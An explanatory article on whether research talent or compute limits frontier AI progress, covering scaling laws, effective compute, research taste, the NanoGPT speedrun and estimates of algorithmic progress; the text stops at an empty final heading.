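# Research talent, algorithms, compute and data in frontier AI development

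## The inputs to a frontier AI model and what "binding constraint" means

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, like the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Only a handful of companies build them. Building one takes computing power ("compute"), data to learn from, and algorithms, which are the methods that turn compute and data into a working model. People devise the algorithms, run the chips and choose the data. A company's talent, meaning the number, skill and experience of its researchers and engineers, therefore affects how much it gets out of everything else it buys.

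Researchers disagree about whether talent or compute holds progress back more, and forecasts of AI progress depend on the answer. If compute is the main constraint, progress would slow sharply once growth in the chip supply slowed, and a sudden abundance of research labour would change little. If talent is the main constraint, slower chip growth would matter less, and AI systems able to do research could speed up progress a great deal.

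### Making a frontier model

Developers start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network predicts each next token, and after every batch the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. A frontier developer repeats this over trillions of tokens, on thousands of chips at once, for weeks or months. The average error of the predictions is called the loss.

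Post-training turns that predictor into something people can use. Developers train it further on examples of good answers and then with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, an automatic check or a human judge scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. The tasks come in "environments", such as a broken piece of software with tests that pass once the model has repaired it. Throughout, staff evaluate each candidate model on benchmarks (standard sets of problems) and use the scores to decide which changes to keep, so a misleading benchmark can waste a lot of work.

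Researchers propose and test changes to the method. Infrastructure engineers make thousands of chips work as one machine and keep it running. Data specialists collect, filter and write the training data. Job adverts are some indication of how specialised this work has become. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found that Anthropic was hiring for a team that builds reinforcement learning (RL) environments and manages outside suppliers of them, OpenAI had 21 openings for work on its own chips, and Elon Musk's xAI had 27 for human-made training data. The research group Epoch AI found that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was looking for an "Inference GPU Performance Optimization Expert".

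In March 2026, research proper made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%. These figures describe the people each company wants to hire rather than its current staff, but total headcount is still clearly a poor measure of research talent.

### Three kinds of compute

Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model the developer releases. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Experimental compute is used for research runs that don't produce the released model, such as small trials of a new design or failed attempts. Inference compute is used to run a trained model, whether to answer customers or to work as an AI agent on the developer's own research.

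Mostly the same chips can do all of these jobs, so a developer that uses more chips for one has fewer for the others. Public figures mostly cover training compute, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

A claim that "compute is the bottleneck" means little unless it specifies which kind of compute is scarce. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of AI that automates its own research, uses "compute" to mean only the inference compute that runs automated researchers. It therefore explicitly leaves open when a shortage of training or experimental compute would stop the process, and its conclusions do not cover chips in general.

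### The scaling law

More parameters and more data make a better predictor, and the improvement follows a regular curve. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, start from the version of this scaling law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never perfectly predictable. Researchers estimate the constants a, b, α and β by fitting the curve to many training runs.

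The second and third terms shrink slowly as N and D grow. If α were 0.3, multiplying the parameters by ten would halve the second term and leave E and the third term unchanged. Enlarging the network without adding data therefore cannot bring the loss below E + b/D^β. Adding data to a network of fixed size has a similar limit, set by E and the second term.

Training compute, C, is approximately 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. A network of 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens thus needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The largest known run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some eighty times as much.

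A developer can use the same C to train a big network on little data or a smaller network on more. Until 2022 most developers followed an earlier scaling law that favoured bigger networks. Switching to Hoffmann's rule requires no new chips, and Ho and colleagues calculate that it cuts the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the frontier models of their day.

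### Effective compute, and where talent comes in

Algorithmic efficiency, written A, measures such savings. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so if the compute needed falls to a third, A triples. They then treat capability as depending on effective compute, A × T, where T is training compute.

Suppose a company trained last year's model with 10^25 FLOP. This year it uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and its researchers have found methods that reach any given result with a third of the compute. T has grown by a factor of 4 and A by a factor of 3, so effective compute has grown by a factor of 12. The new model should be about as good as one trained using last year's methods and 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

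The multiplication is valid only if an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a large run as in a small one. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that this does not hold for pretraining, where gains are faster at frontier scale. The result also depends on which improvements A includes. The best-known estimate, from Ho and colleagues, is that the compute requirement halves about every eight months. It covers only pretraining, so it leaves out better fine-tuning and techniques such as prompting a model to reason in steps.

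The formula A × T has no term for the number of researchers. Talent affects it indirectly, most obviously through A. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, the rate at which A rises depends on human researchers, the capabilities of the AI systems that help them, experimental and inference compute, and how high A already is, since later improvements may be harder to find. Researchers therefore directly affect the growth of A, not its level. A company that lost all its researchers would keep its current methods, apart from any know-how they carried in their heads, but it would find few new ones.

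Engineers also affect T. The training compute a company gets is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the length of the run, and the fraction of peak speed that the run achieves. If better engineering lifts that fraction from 30% to 40%, T rises by a third with no new hardware.

The scaling law measures data only by the number of tokens, but a network can learn more from a trillion well-chosen tokens than from a trillion carelessly gathered ones. In calculations of effective compute, this gain appears as a higher A, because the same capability now takes less training.

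In the worked example, chips account for the factor of 4 and also for part of the threefold gain in A, because the researchers found that gain partly by running experiments on chips. How large a part is one of the main points in dispute.

### Three meanings of "binding constraint"

People who call talent or compute "the binding constraint" can mean quite different things by it.

In the strict sense, an input is a binding constraint when adding more of any other input would achieve nothing. For example, talent is the binding constraint at a company whose chips sit idle because nobody has an experiment worth running.

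In the marginal sense, an input binds when a little more of it would add more to progress than a little more of any other input. The usual comparison is an extra dollar spent on each input. Comparing a 1% increase in each input can give a different answer, because 1% more of a billion-dollar fleet of chips costs far more than 1% more of a small staff.

In the explanatory sense, the binding input is the one for which differences between competitors best explain which company or country is ahead. An input that every competitor has in equal amounts cannot explain the ranking, even if they all need it.

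Economists link the strict and marginal senses with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At σ = 0 the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers, and the scarcer one binds strictly. Between 0 and 1 they are complements, so adding more of only one still raises output, but by less and less, towards a ceiling. Above 1 they are substitutes, and there is no such ceiling. Nobody has a firm value of σ for research labour and compute at AI companies. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated that the two are substitutes in one version of their model and complements in another.

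Cunningham and colleagues apply a standard economic result to AI research. A company that minimises its costs moves money between inputs until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount to output. No input is then a binding constraint per dollar. An input can bind in this sense only if the company cannot buy as much as it wants at the going price (for example, because chips have sold out or the right people will not move), or if it has misjudged where to spend. The same derivation shows that, under constant returns to scale, 1% more of an input raises output by a percentage equal to that input's share of spending. If 70% of a research budget went on compute and 30% on staff, 1% more compute would raise research output by 0.7% and 1% more staff by 0.3%.

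A made-up example shows how the senses of "binding constraint" can differ. Companies X and Y each employ 100 researchers at $1 million a year apiece. X rents 40,000 chips and Y rents 10,000, at $25,000 per chip per year. If a year's progress equals the square root of the product of researchers and chips, X makes 2,000 units of progress and Y makes 1,000.

The binding constraint at X depends on which question is being asked. Strictly, neither talent nor compute binds, since more of either would help. Per dollar, talent binds by a wide margin, because $10 million buys either ten researchers, for about 4.9% more progress, or 400 chips, for about 0.5%. A 1% increase in either input, however, adds the same amount of progress. Compute explains why X is ahead of Y, because their staffs are identical.

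Suppose instead that one researcher can keep at most 200 chips usefully busy, and every ten busy chips yield one unit of progress. X can use only 20,000 of its chips and makes 2,000 units, while Y uses all 10,000 of its chips and makes 1,000. Talent now binds strictly at X and compute binds strictly at Y, but compute still explains X's lead. The staff, chips and results are the same as before, so an outsider who sees only those numbers cannot tell whether another thousand chips would help X a little or not at all. Anyone who tries to identify the binding constraint by comparing companies is in roughly the same position.

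### How fast the inputs are growing

Most of the rates below come from Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* and its *Trends in AI* dashboard, which was last updated in November 2026. The staff figure comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who take it from Epoch AI's data.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | Epoch AI |
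| Cost of training | 3.5× | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | Epoch AI |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× | Epoch AI |
| Total staff at frontier developers, 2023–2025 | 2–3× | Cunningham and colleagues |

Training compute is growing mostly because developers are spending more on it. Training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 each year, and the compute that chips provide per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5. Multiplied together, these give roughly the fivefold annual growth in the table.

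Training compute has also grown about twice as fast as the supply of new chips, which cannot go on indefinitely. New chip capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, and growth then slowed to the present rate. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report signs of a further slowdown since then, but they are not statistically significant. So far OpenAI and Anthropic have avoided this limit by increasing their compute faster than the world total has grown. Epoch AI expects that within a few years the top developers may hold a much larger share of that total, after which their growth would depend more directly on how many chips the world makes.

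Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. To the extent that agents can do research, this supply of research labor is growing faster than any company's staff.

Staff numbers are less reliable. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* recorded OpenAI growing from 375 people to 770 within a year and Anthropic from 85 to 300, when both were still small. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI planned to grow roughly 1.8-fold by the end of the year, from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000. Many of those hires were to be in sales and product work. Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. Epoch AI warns that its figure for Google covers only the main AI division, while its figure for OpenAI includes support staff whose counterparts at Google may not be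 counted.

With compute spending tripling each year, OpenAI's hiring plan implies more chips per employee. Whether it also implies more chips per researcher depends on how much of the compute serves customers and how many new staff do research, and OpenAI publishes neither figure. In their calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that human research labour and experimental compute have both roughly tripled each year. If that is right, the industry's past growth is little help in estimating σ, because that requires periods or companies in which one input grew and the other did not.

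## How skilled researchers find better algorithms

Many promising ideas for training a better model don't work, and the only way to be sure is to try them. AI developers therefore test many ideas cheaply, drop most of them, and use the few that remain in one very expensive training run. Skilled people help at every stage, and their mistakes cost far more late in the process than early on.

### The research loop

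A researcher first proposes a change to the algorithm. For example, they might suspect that the network uses as much computation on easy tokens as on hard ones, and suggest a way to use less on the easy ones. Proposing good changes depends largely on knowing what others have tried and where the current method is wasteful. Rejecting a bad proposal early can save someone a week of writing code.

The researcher then trains two small models, one with the change and one without, and compares their losses. Each run might use a thousandth of the main run's compute. The comparison can mislead in either direction. For example, a bug can make a good idea look useless. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed a public training contest in which compiled code silently ignored one of the settings for months before an AI agent noticed.

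Luck can also make a useless idea look good. Suppose that 10 out of 200 ideas work, and that a small run detects 80% of the good ones but also passes 5% of the bad ones. The team ends up with 8 real improvements and 9 or 10 false ones. Repeating the runs with different random starting values filters out the false ones but takes more compute. If better judgement raises the number of good ideas on the list to 20, the same 200 runs yield 16 real improvements and 9 false ones, so an idea that passes the test is more likely to be a real improvement.

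Researchers test whether an improvement will hold at full scale by training models of several sizes with and without it, fitting a curve to each set of losses, and extending both curves. The main run may be thousands of times larger than the biggest test, so small errors matter. If a change saves 20% of the compute at test scale and the saving shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in size, it saves only 6% in a run a thousand times larger. Other savings grow with size, and a team that judges changes by its smallest runs will discard them.

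The surviving changes also have to work together. Two changes that each save 20% of the compute would save 36% together if they were independent, but if both remove the same waste, adding the second saves nothing more. Ten changes allow 1,024 combinations, far too many to test, so most teams add changes one at a time and retest. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) describes the alternative, a "yolo run", in which a researcher with deep intuition makes many ambitious changes at once. This saves dozens of experiments when it works, but when it fails, the researcher doesn't know which change caused the failure.

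Finally, the team decides what goes into the main run. A failure at this stage wastes weeks of a whole cluster's time and delays the release. A change that would save 1% of the compute is not worth a 2% risk of ruining the run, so much of the skill is in knowing what to leave out. No developer wants to pay to repeat the main run without each change, so even after a successful run, the team knows little about what each change contributed.

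### How small runs guide large ones

Small runs are informative only if the researcher configures the large run correctly, and many of the settings, called hyperparameters, depend on the size of the run. The most important is the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move after each batch. Too high a rate makes training unstable, and too low a rate wastes compute.

*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) points out that finding the best learning rate by trial at full size is too expensive for developers. Trying fifty settings would take fifty main runs. Trying them on smaller models that each need a thousandth of the compute would use 5% of the compute of one main run, but the researcher must then convert the best small-scale setting into the right large-scale one, which is called hyperparameter transfer.

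In 2021 Greg Yang and colleagues published the best-known method, μTransfer. It deals with the width of a network, d, meaning the number of units in each layer. Each unit adds up signals from the d units below it. If all d of the incoming weights shift by the same small amount in a coordinated way, the total shift in the unit's output grows in proportion to d, so a learning rate that is gentle in a narrow network is violent in a wide one. Yang's rule for the hidden layers is

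η = η_base / d

where η is the learning rate the developer uses and η_base is a constant found by tuning a small model. The method also rescales the random starting weights. A best rate of 0.01 at width 256 thus becomes about 0.0003 at width 8,192, because the network is 32 times wider.

According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), Yang's group validated this on models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, and a later study reached 10 billion. Researchers have also found plenty of conditions under which the simple rule falls short:

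- The small model can be too small. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) reports a slight penalty when the learning rate comes from a model of 58 million parameters.
- The benefit appears mainly early in training unless the developer also adjusts weight decay, a steady pull of the parameters towards zero, as *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) notes. Large models train for longer, so this matters most where mistakes are dearest.
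- A new architecture can need a new rule. In *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026), the learning rate did not transfer at all for one design until the researchers derived a different scaling for it. Whether settings transfer between networks with different numbers of layers is still in dispute.

Even where the best learning rate settles as networks widen, it may do so too slowly to be useful. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) explains that it has to settle faster than the model's performance does. The theory is also incomplete, because learning rates transfer well in practice even when its assumptions do not hold.

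Tuning affects which ideas researchers keep. If a new design is tested at the learning rate chosen for the old one, a real improvement can perform worse than the well-tuned baseline. An experienced researcher is more likely to recognise that the learning rate caused the poor result.

### Research taste as selection

Researchers usually have more ideas than they have the resources to test. Research taste is the skill of judging, before testing, which ideas and experiments will be useful. A simple model shows how valuable this skill is.

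Suppose a team writes down a long list of ideas and predicts the value of each. Let ρ be the correlation between predicted and true value: 0 means the predictions are worthless, and 1 means they rank the ideas perfectly. If both follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) and the team tests the top 10% of its list, the expected value of the ideas it tests is

ρ × φ(z)/p = ρ × 0.1755/0.1 = ρ × 1.755

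measured in standard deviations above the average idea. Here p is the fraction tested, z is the cut-off that the top 10% of predictions exceed (1.28 standard deviations), and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at that point. The top tenth of predictions lie on average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, and a fraction ρ of that lead carries over to the true values.

With ρ = 0.3 the tested ideas are worth 0.53 standard deviations on average, and with ρ = 0.6 they are worth 1.05. The better judge gets twice as much from the same number of experiments, with no extra compute. To match this, the weaker judge would have to test only the top-rated one in about 1,700 ideas instead of one in ten, and so would need about 170 times as many ideas.

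Taste matters much less when a team can test many ideas. Suppose the team tests 100 ideas out of 1,000, measures each one exactly, and keeps only the best. Under the same assumptions, the best idea is only about 8% better with ρ = 0.6 than with ρ = 0.3, because 100 accurate tests make up for most of the bad guesses. Taste therefore matters most for large experiments, because even a rich company can run only a few of them.

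The model assumes that every test uses the same resources, that one value of ρ applies to all ideas, and that the values of ideas follow a bell curve. Research payoffs are probably more skewed, with a few ideas worth far more than the rest. If the logarithms of the payoffs follow a bell curve instead, and ρ measures how well the team predicts those logarithms, raising ρ from 0.3 to 0.6 multiplies the average payoff by about 1.5 when the skew is moderate and by about 1.9 when it is strong. But much of that average comes from rare successes, and a team that runs twenty tests a year may never have one. Someone may also be good at ranking small refinements but bad at recognising breakthroughs, and a single ρ cannot represent that difference.

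Ideas also overlap. If a team's top fifty ideas are all versions of one insight, the team learns little more from testing all fifty than from testing a few. Different researchers' insights can overlap too. In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, a lab can run ten large experiments, and a star researcher gets insights from three of them while a "merely very good" one gets insights from two. Hiring more of the very good researchers does not help much, because they find the same two insights.

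*Pseudocode for the model*, an unfinished draft of a model of AI-driven research, instead represents taste as the number of random experiments, T, that a team considers before running the one with the highest expected gain per unit of working time. If payoffs followed a bell curve and every experiment took equally long, the chosen experiment's expected payoff would be 0.56 standard deviations above the mean for T = 2 and 1.03 for T = 4, nearly the same as for ρ = 0.3 and ρ = 0.6. Unlike ρ, which cannot exceed 1, T has no upper limit.

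### How well researchers predict results

There is a little direct evidence on how large ρ is. Under the bell-curve assumptions, a judge picks the better of two random ideas with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. This probability is 60% for ρ = 0.3 and 70% for ρ = 0.6, so raising accuracy from 60% to 70% doubles the value of selection.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing and showed them 45 pairs of ideas from published papers in their own specialities. Five researchers judged each pair, taking about nine minutes each, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time. The best-scoring researcher in each speciality was right 60.0% of the time overall, but this isn't evidence of skill, because Wen, Si and colleagues picked those researchers using the same pairs, of which there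 were only about nine per speciality. The best of five people tossing coins would get about 69%.

These experts showed no taste on this test, but with only 45 pairs, the result is compatible with a ρ of up to about 0.4. Both ideas in each pair had also appeared in a paper, so the obviously bad ones were missing, and the experts were judging written summaries of other people's work. A researcher choosing the next experiment on a familiar codebase has a much easier job. The outcomes were at least partly predictable, since a language model that Wen and colleagues trained on earlier results picked the winner in 64.4% of the same pairs.

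Researchers do not agree much with one another either. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton had ten AI safety researchers score research proposals written by an AI model. Before discussion, two researchers shared the same preference between two proposals 53% of the time. Two judges who each have ρ = 0.3 and make independent errors would agree about that often. Agreement rose to 68% only for judgements in which the researcher felt strongly confident after discussion, and to an estimated 77% once the benchmark also excluded close calls. Nobody ran the proposed experiments, so these figures measure consensus rather than accuracy, but they suggest that researchers have some sense of when to trust their own judgement.

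The cleanest experiment on how much compute researchers save by choosing well what to test used an AI agent as the researcher. In *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026), the agent wrote 15 candidate programs at each step and ran only one. When a language model chose which to run, the agent needed about 15 hours to match what it achieved in 24 hours with random choices. Its average final score over 20 tasks rose from 0.684 to 0.711, where 1 is the best published result. Letting the model run small pilot experiments before choosing raised the score to 0.729. Running all 15 candidates every time and keeping the best, without counting the extra compute, gave 0.748. The model's judgement alone therefore achieved about 40% of the gain from running every candidate, and its judgement with pilots achieved about 70%. These were small tasks on a single chip, but the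 experiment held the ideas constant and varied only the choice among them, which no study of human researchers has done.

### The NanoGPT speedrun and Muon

The NanoGPT speedrun is the best public documentation of people improving a training method. Contestants train a small language model of about 124 million parameters on eight Nvidia H100 chips, and whoever reaches a fixed loss in the shortest time holds the record. Each record is published with its code.

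Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. Each record increased speed by only about 4.5% on average. METR classified each contribution by how deep the idea was and where it came from. Fairly shallow work, such as adjusting a setting, switching to a better library or adapting a known technique, contributed a factor of about 21 to the speed-up, and deep ideas and breakthroughs contributed the remaining factor of about 1.5. Techniques that contributors imported unchanged gave a factor of 6.7, ones they adapted gave 3.0, and ones they invented gave 1.6.

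Muon, the third record, is METR's one example of a breakthrough. It is an optimizer, the rule that turns the corrections from each batch into changes to the parameters. The correction to a matrix of weights tends to be large in a few directions and tiny in the others. Muon evens it out so that the matrix changes by a similar amount in every direction, using a short series of matrix multiplications, which AI chips perform very quickly. The Chinese developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later used Muon to train models vastly larger than the one in the contest. A small group with a few chips therefore found something that well-funded companies wanted. The speed-up factors understate deep ideas like Muon because they measure only what an idea did for one small model.

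Keller Jordan, the contest's founder, expects some of the tricks not to scale to larger models. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* compares the gains at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters and finds them similar, though slightly larger in the small model. The paper also estimates that training efficiency for models like these has improved about 1.6-fold a year since 2019, far slower than the contest's 31-fold gain in under two years. Most of the first twenty records came from adopting methods that the rest of the field already had.

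Once the borrowed ideas ran out, progress became harder. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds through new techniques, many of them unpublished elsewhere. Wang (2026) reported that an AI system had cut it to 77 seconds by June 2026. In a related contest that limits changes mostly to the optimizer, AI agents took about 10,000 runs to reduce the number of training steps from 2,990 to 2,930 (Prime Intellect, *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*, 2026).

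The speedrun is weak evidence on how much individuals differ. It lists only successes, so nobody can calculate how often each contributor's ideas worked. A test also takes minutes on eight chips, so contributors can make up for weaker research taste by trying many ideas. Taste should matter more at a frontier developer, where a single informative experiment may occupy thousands of chips.

### How much taste varies, and the room above the best

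The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to quantify how much researchers differ in skill. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines research taste as skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them, and measures it by the value a researcher gets per experiment. The model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value per experiment as the median researcher, which means that each standard deviation of skill multiplies that value by about 1.5. The group's earlier forecast, AI 2027, estimated a roughly threefold gap between a company's median and best researchers.

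These estimates are largely judgements. The group says that many of its parameters are intuitive guesses, and only twelve people answered its survey on the shape of the distribution. The selection model above offers a rough check. Since ρ cannot exceed 1, the best researcher can pick 3.7 times as well as the median one only if the median researcher's ρ is below 0.27. That is believable given how badly the experts did in the study by Wen and colleagues, but it is not believable that the best researcher has the almost perfect foresight this would then require. If the gap is 3.7, much of it must come from proposing better ideas and learning more from each result.

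The forecast depends heavily on this ratio. If taste varies a lot among people, an AI system that moves up through the human range gains a lot from each step and could then speed up its own improvement. The model combines the ratio with how fast AI taste improves and how fast new ideas get harder to find. In the median case, with better taste as the only source of progress, each doubling of the speed-up from AI takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings get faster instead. The model sets a company's taste to the average of its researchers' taste, which probably undervalues the best researchers, since they often choose the experiments that everyone else runs.

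Oliver Sourbut is more sceptical that it is possible to do much better than the best human teams. In *You can't skip exploration* he attributes research output to throughput (how many experiments a team runs), modelling efficiency (how much general insight it draws from each) and exploration quality (how informative its chosen experiments are). Taste contributes to exploration quality, but people acquire it mostly by seeing how experiments in their own field turn out, and it goes out of date as the field changes. The number of experiments a team can run therefore limits how fast it can develop taste, however clever its members are.

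Choosing experiments more carefully also has diminishing returns, at least if payoffs follow a bell curve. A perfect judge who picks the best tenth of ideas gets an average payoff 1.76 standard deviations above the mean. Picking the best hundredth gets 2.67, and the best thousandth 3.37, so each tenfold increase in the number of ideas considered adds less than the last. Returns increase instead when payoffs are strongly skewed. In the strongly skewed case above, with ρ = 0.6, the same three levels of selectivity yield about 5, 13 and 29 times the payoff of the average idea. The room for improvement on human taste therefore depends largely on how common enormous payoffs are. The speedrun is a poor guide to their frequency because it shows steady small gains on one small model.

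Wen and colleagues' results count partly against Sourbut. After training on 6,000 pairs of older ideas, their model went from chance to 77% accuracy on their full test set without running any new experiments, so more taste can be learned from old results than people have learned from them. But an older model whose knowledge ended in 2021 reached only 53.7% after the same training. Wen and colleagues suspect that outdated knowledge and weaker reasoning were both part of the reason, and the first explanation fits Sourbut's view that taste goes stale. Sourbut leaves open how high the ceiling on taste is, because copies of an AI system could share their observations and see far more experiments than any person.

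If taste comes mainly from experience with experiments, talent and compute are harder to separate than they look. A large research cluster gives a company more results and, over time, better researchers. When one of those researchers moves to a competitor and does well, the success looks like pure talent, although the first company's compute helped to produce it.

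## Why many algorithmic gains appear only in large training runs

Some changes to the training method save a far larger share of the compute in a large run than in a small one, so the value of a good idea depends partly on how much compute is available. If most past gains came from changes that work best in large runs, some of the progress that people credit to researchers came from bigger clusters.

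### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho and colleagues estimated their eight-month halving time from the results of 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. For each model, they recorded the number of parameters, the amount of training data, the date, and how well it predicted text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an older text collection. They then fitted the scaling law, modified so that each parameter and each token counts for a fixed percentage more every year. In effect, they attributed to algorithms any improvement that bigger networks and more data could not explain.

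"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The average trend from its ten best-fitting models implies that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 (later papers often give 2012 to 2023) improved performance as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period.

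Ho and colleagues warned against relying on the 22,000-fold figure. Their data contain no direct evidence of even a 10,000-fold gain. Compute and algorithms also improved together, so few very large models were built with old methods. More such models would have helped separate the two causes.

Another problem, described in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025), is that the method assumes all developers have equally good algorithms in any given year. However, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that developers differ by a factor of up to 61 in the compute they need for the same capability. If developers with better algorithms also use more data, the fitted curve overstates the effect of data and understates the rate of algorithmic progress. If better algorithms let developers use less data,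 the curve overstates the rate of progress.

Ho and colleagues may have overestimated the rate of algorithmic progress. The data exponent, β, is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in their fit. A fit that understates the effect of data attributes too much progress to algorithms, and in a first-pass calculation Whitfill estimated that this overstates the rate about ninefold. Applied to the whole estimate, that correction would lengthen the halving time from eight months to about six years. However, the two sets of results could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

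### Testing the improvements one at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started with a small, 3.6-million-parameter version of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. They then swapped one component at a time for an alternative and measured how much each swap changed the compute needed to reach the same loss.

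Most single changes gave gains of less than 2×. The largest gain, 1.87×, came from moving normalisation, which keeps signals at a steady size, from after each layer's main computation to before it. The optimizer AdamW gave 1.67× over the older SGD, a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44×, and a newer activation function gave 1.17×. Three common learning-rate schedules differed by less than 5%.

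Together, the changes also saved less compute than their individual estimates predicted. Multiplying those estimates, including the one for switching to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, gives a 21.7-fold saving, but the actual saving was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform far worse than it did in the Model T. Similarly, removing one part from a network can make that part seem more important than it is if the other parts were chosen to work with it.

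They could not test everything, so they included published estimates for three other improvements: 2× for mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parameters for each token, 3× for better datasets, and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. This brings the combined gain to about 76×, which is still some 290 times smaller than 22,000×. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports a similarly modest gain of about 3.5× from a team that combined three popular improvements in a model with 165 million parameters.

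### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues then checked whether the savings change with model size. They trained LSTMs and Transformers at many sizes, from 1.6 million parameters up to 20.5 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the Transformers. The LSTM, a leading design before 2017, reads text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size, while a Transformer can look back at every earlier token directly.

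The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach a loss of 4.4. But when Gundlach and colleagues reversed four post-2017 changes to the Transformer, it became slightly less efficient by a similar factor at every size. The choice between AdamW and SGD also made little difference to scaling.

No single number can describe an improvement like the Transformer, so they define the compute-equivalent gain as a function, f(C). If the old method uses compute C, the new method reaches the same performance with C/f(C). Suppose the two methods follow these power laws:

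old method: loss = E + a/C^p

new method: loss = E + b/C^q

Setting the old method's loss at C equal to the new method's loss at C/f(C) gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q)

If p and q are equal, the exponent of C is zero, so f is constant and a test at any size shows how large the gain is. If q is larger than p, the gain grows with compute.

Gundlach and colleagues' fit gives a = 39.7 and p = 0.067 for the LSTM, and b = 86.2 and q = 0.093 for the Transformer. With C in FLOP, f(C) is then about 0.00024 × C^0.28, so each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the gain. The gain is about 7 at 10^16 FLOP, 50 at 10^19 and 340 at 10^22.

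The gain at compute C depends on whether C is the LSTM's compute or the Transformer's. A Transformer could match an LSTM trained with 10^22 FLOP using 340 times less compute. But an LSTM would need over 3,000 times more compute to match a Transformer trained with 10^22 FLOP, because that Transformer reaches a much lower loss, and the compute gap between the two designs is larger at lower loss. Gundlach and colleagues' totals for large runs appear to use this second comparison.

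### Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling

The other large gain came from the switch to Hoffmann's rule for dividing compute between parameters and data. Under the earlier rule, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, a run with ten times the compute should use 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much data. Hoffmann's rule, called Chinchilla scaling, increases both roughly 3.2 times. Later work traced Kaplan's error to the use of small models, parameters left out of the count, and a warm-up period at the start of training that did not change with the size of the run.

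Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute developers would save by switching from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling, assuming that Chinchilla scaling is right and that developers had actually followed Kaplan. By their formula, the two rules perform almost identically at around 10^19 FLOP, but switching reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and about 18 at 10^24. A team whose largest run was 10^19 FLOP would therefore have gained little from discovering the mistake in Kaplan's rule.

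### Rebuilding the historical total

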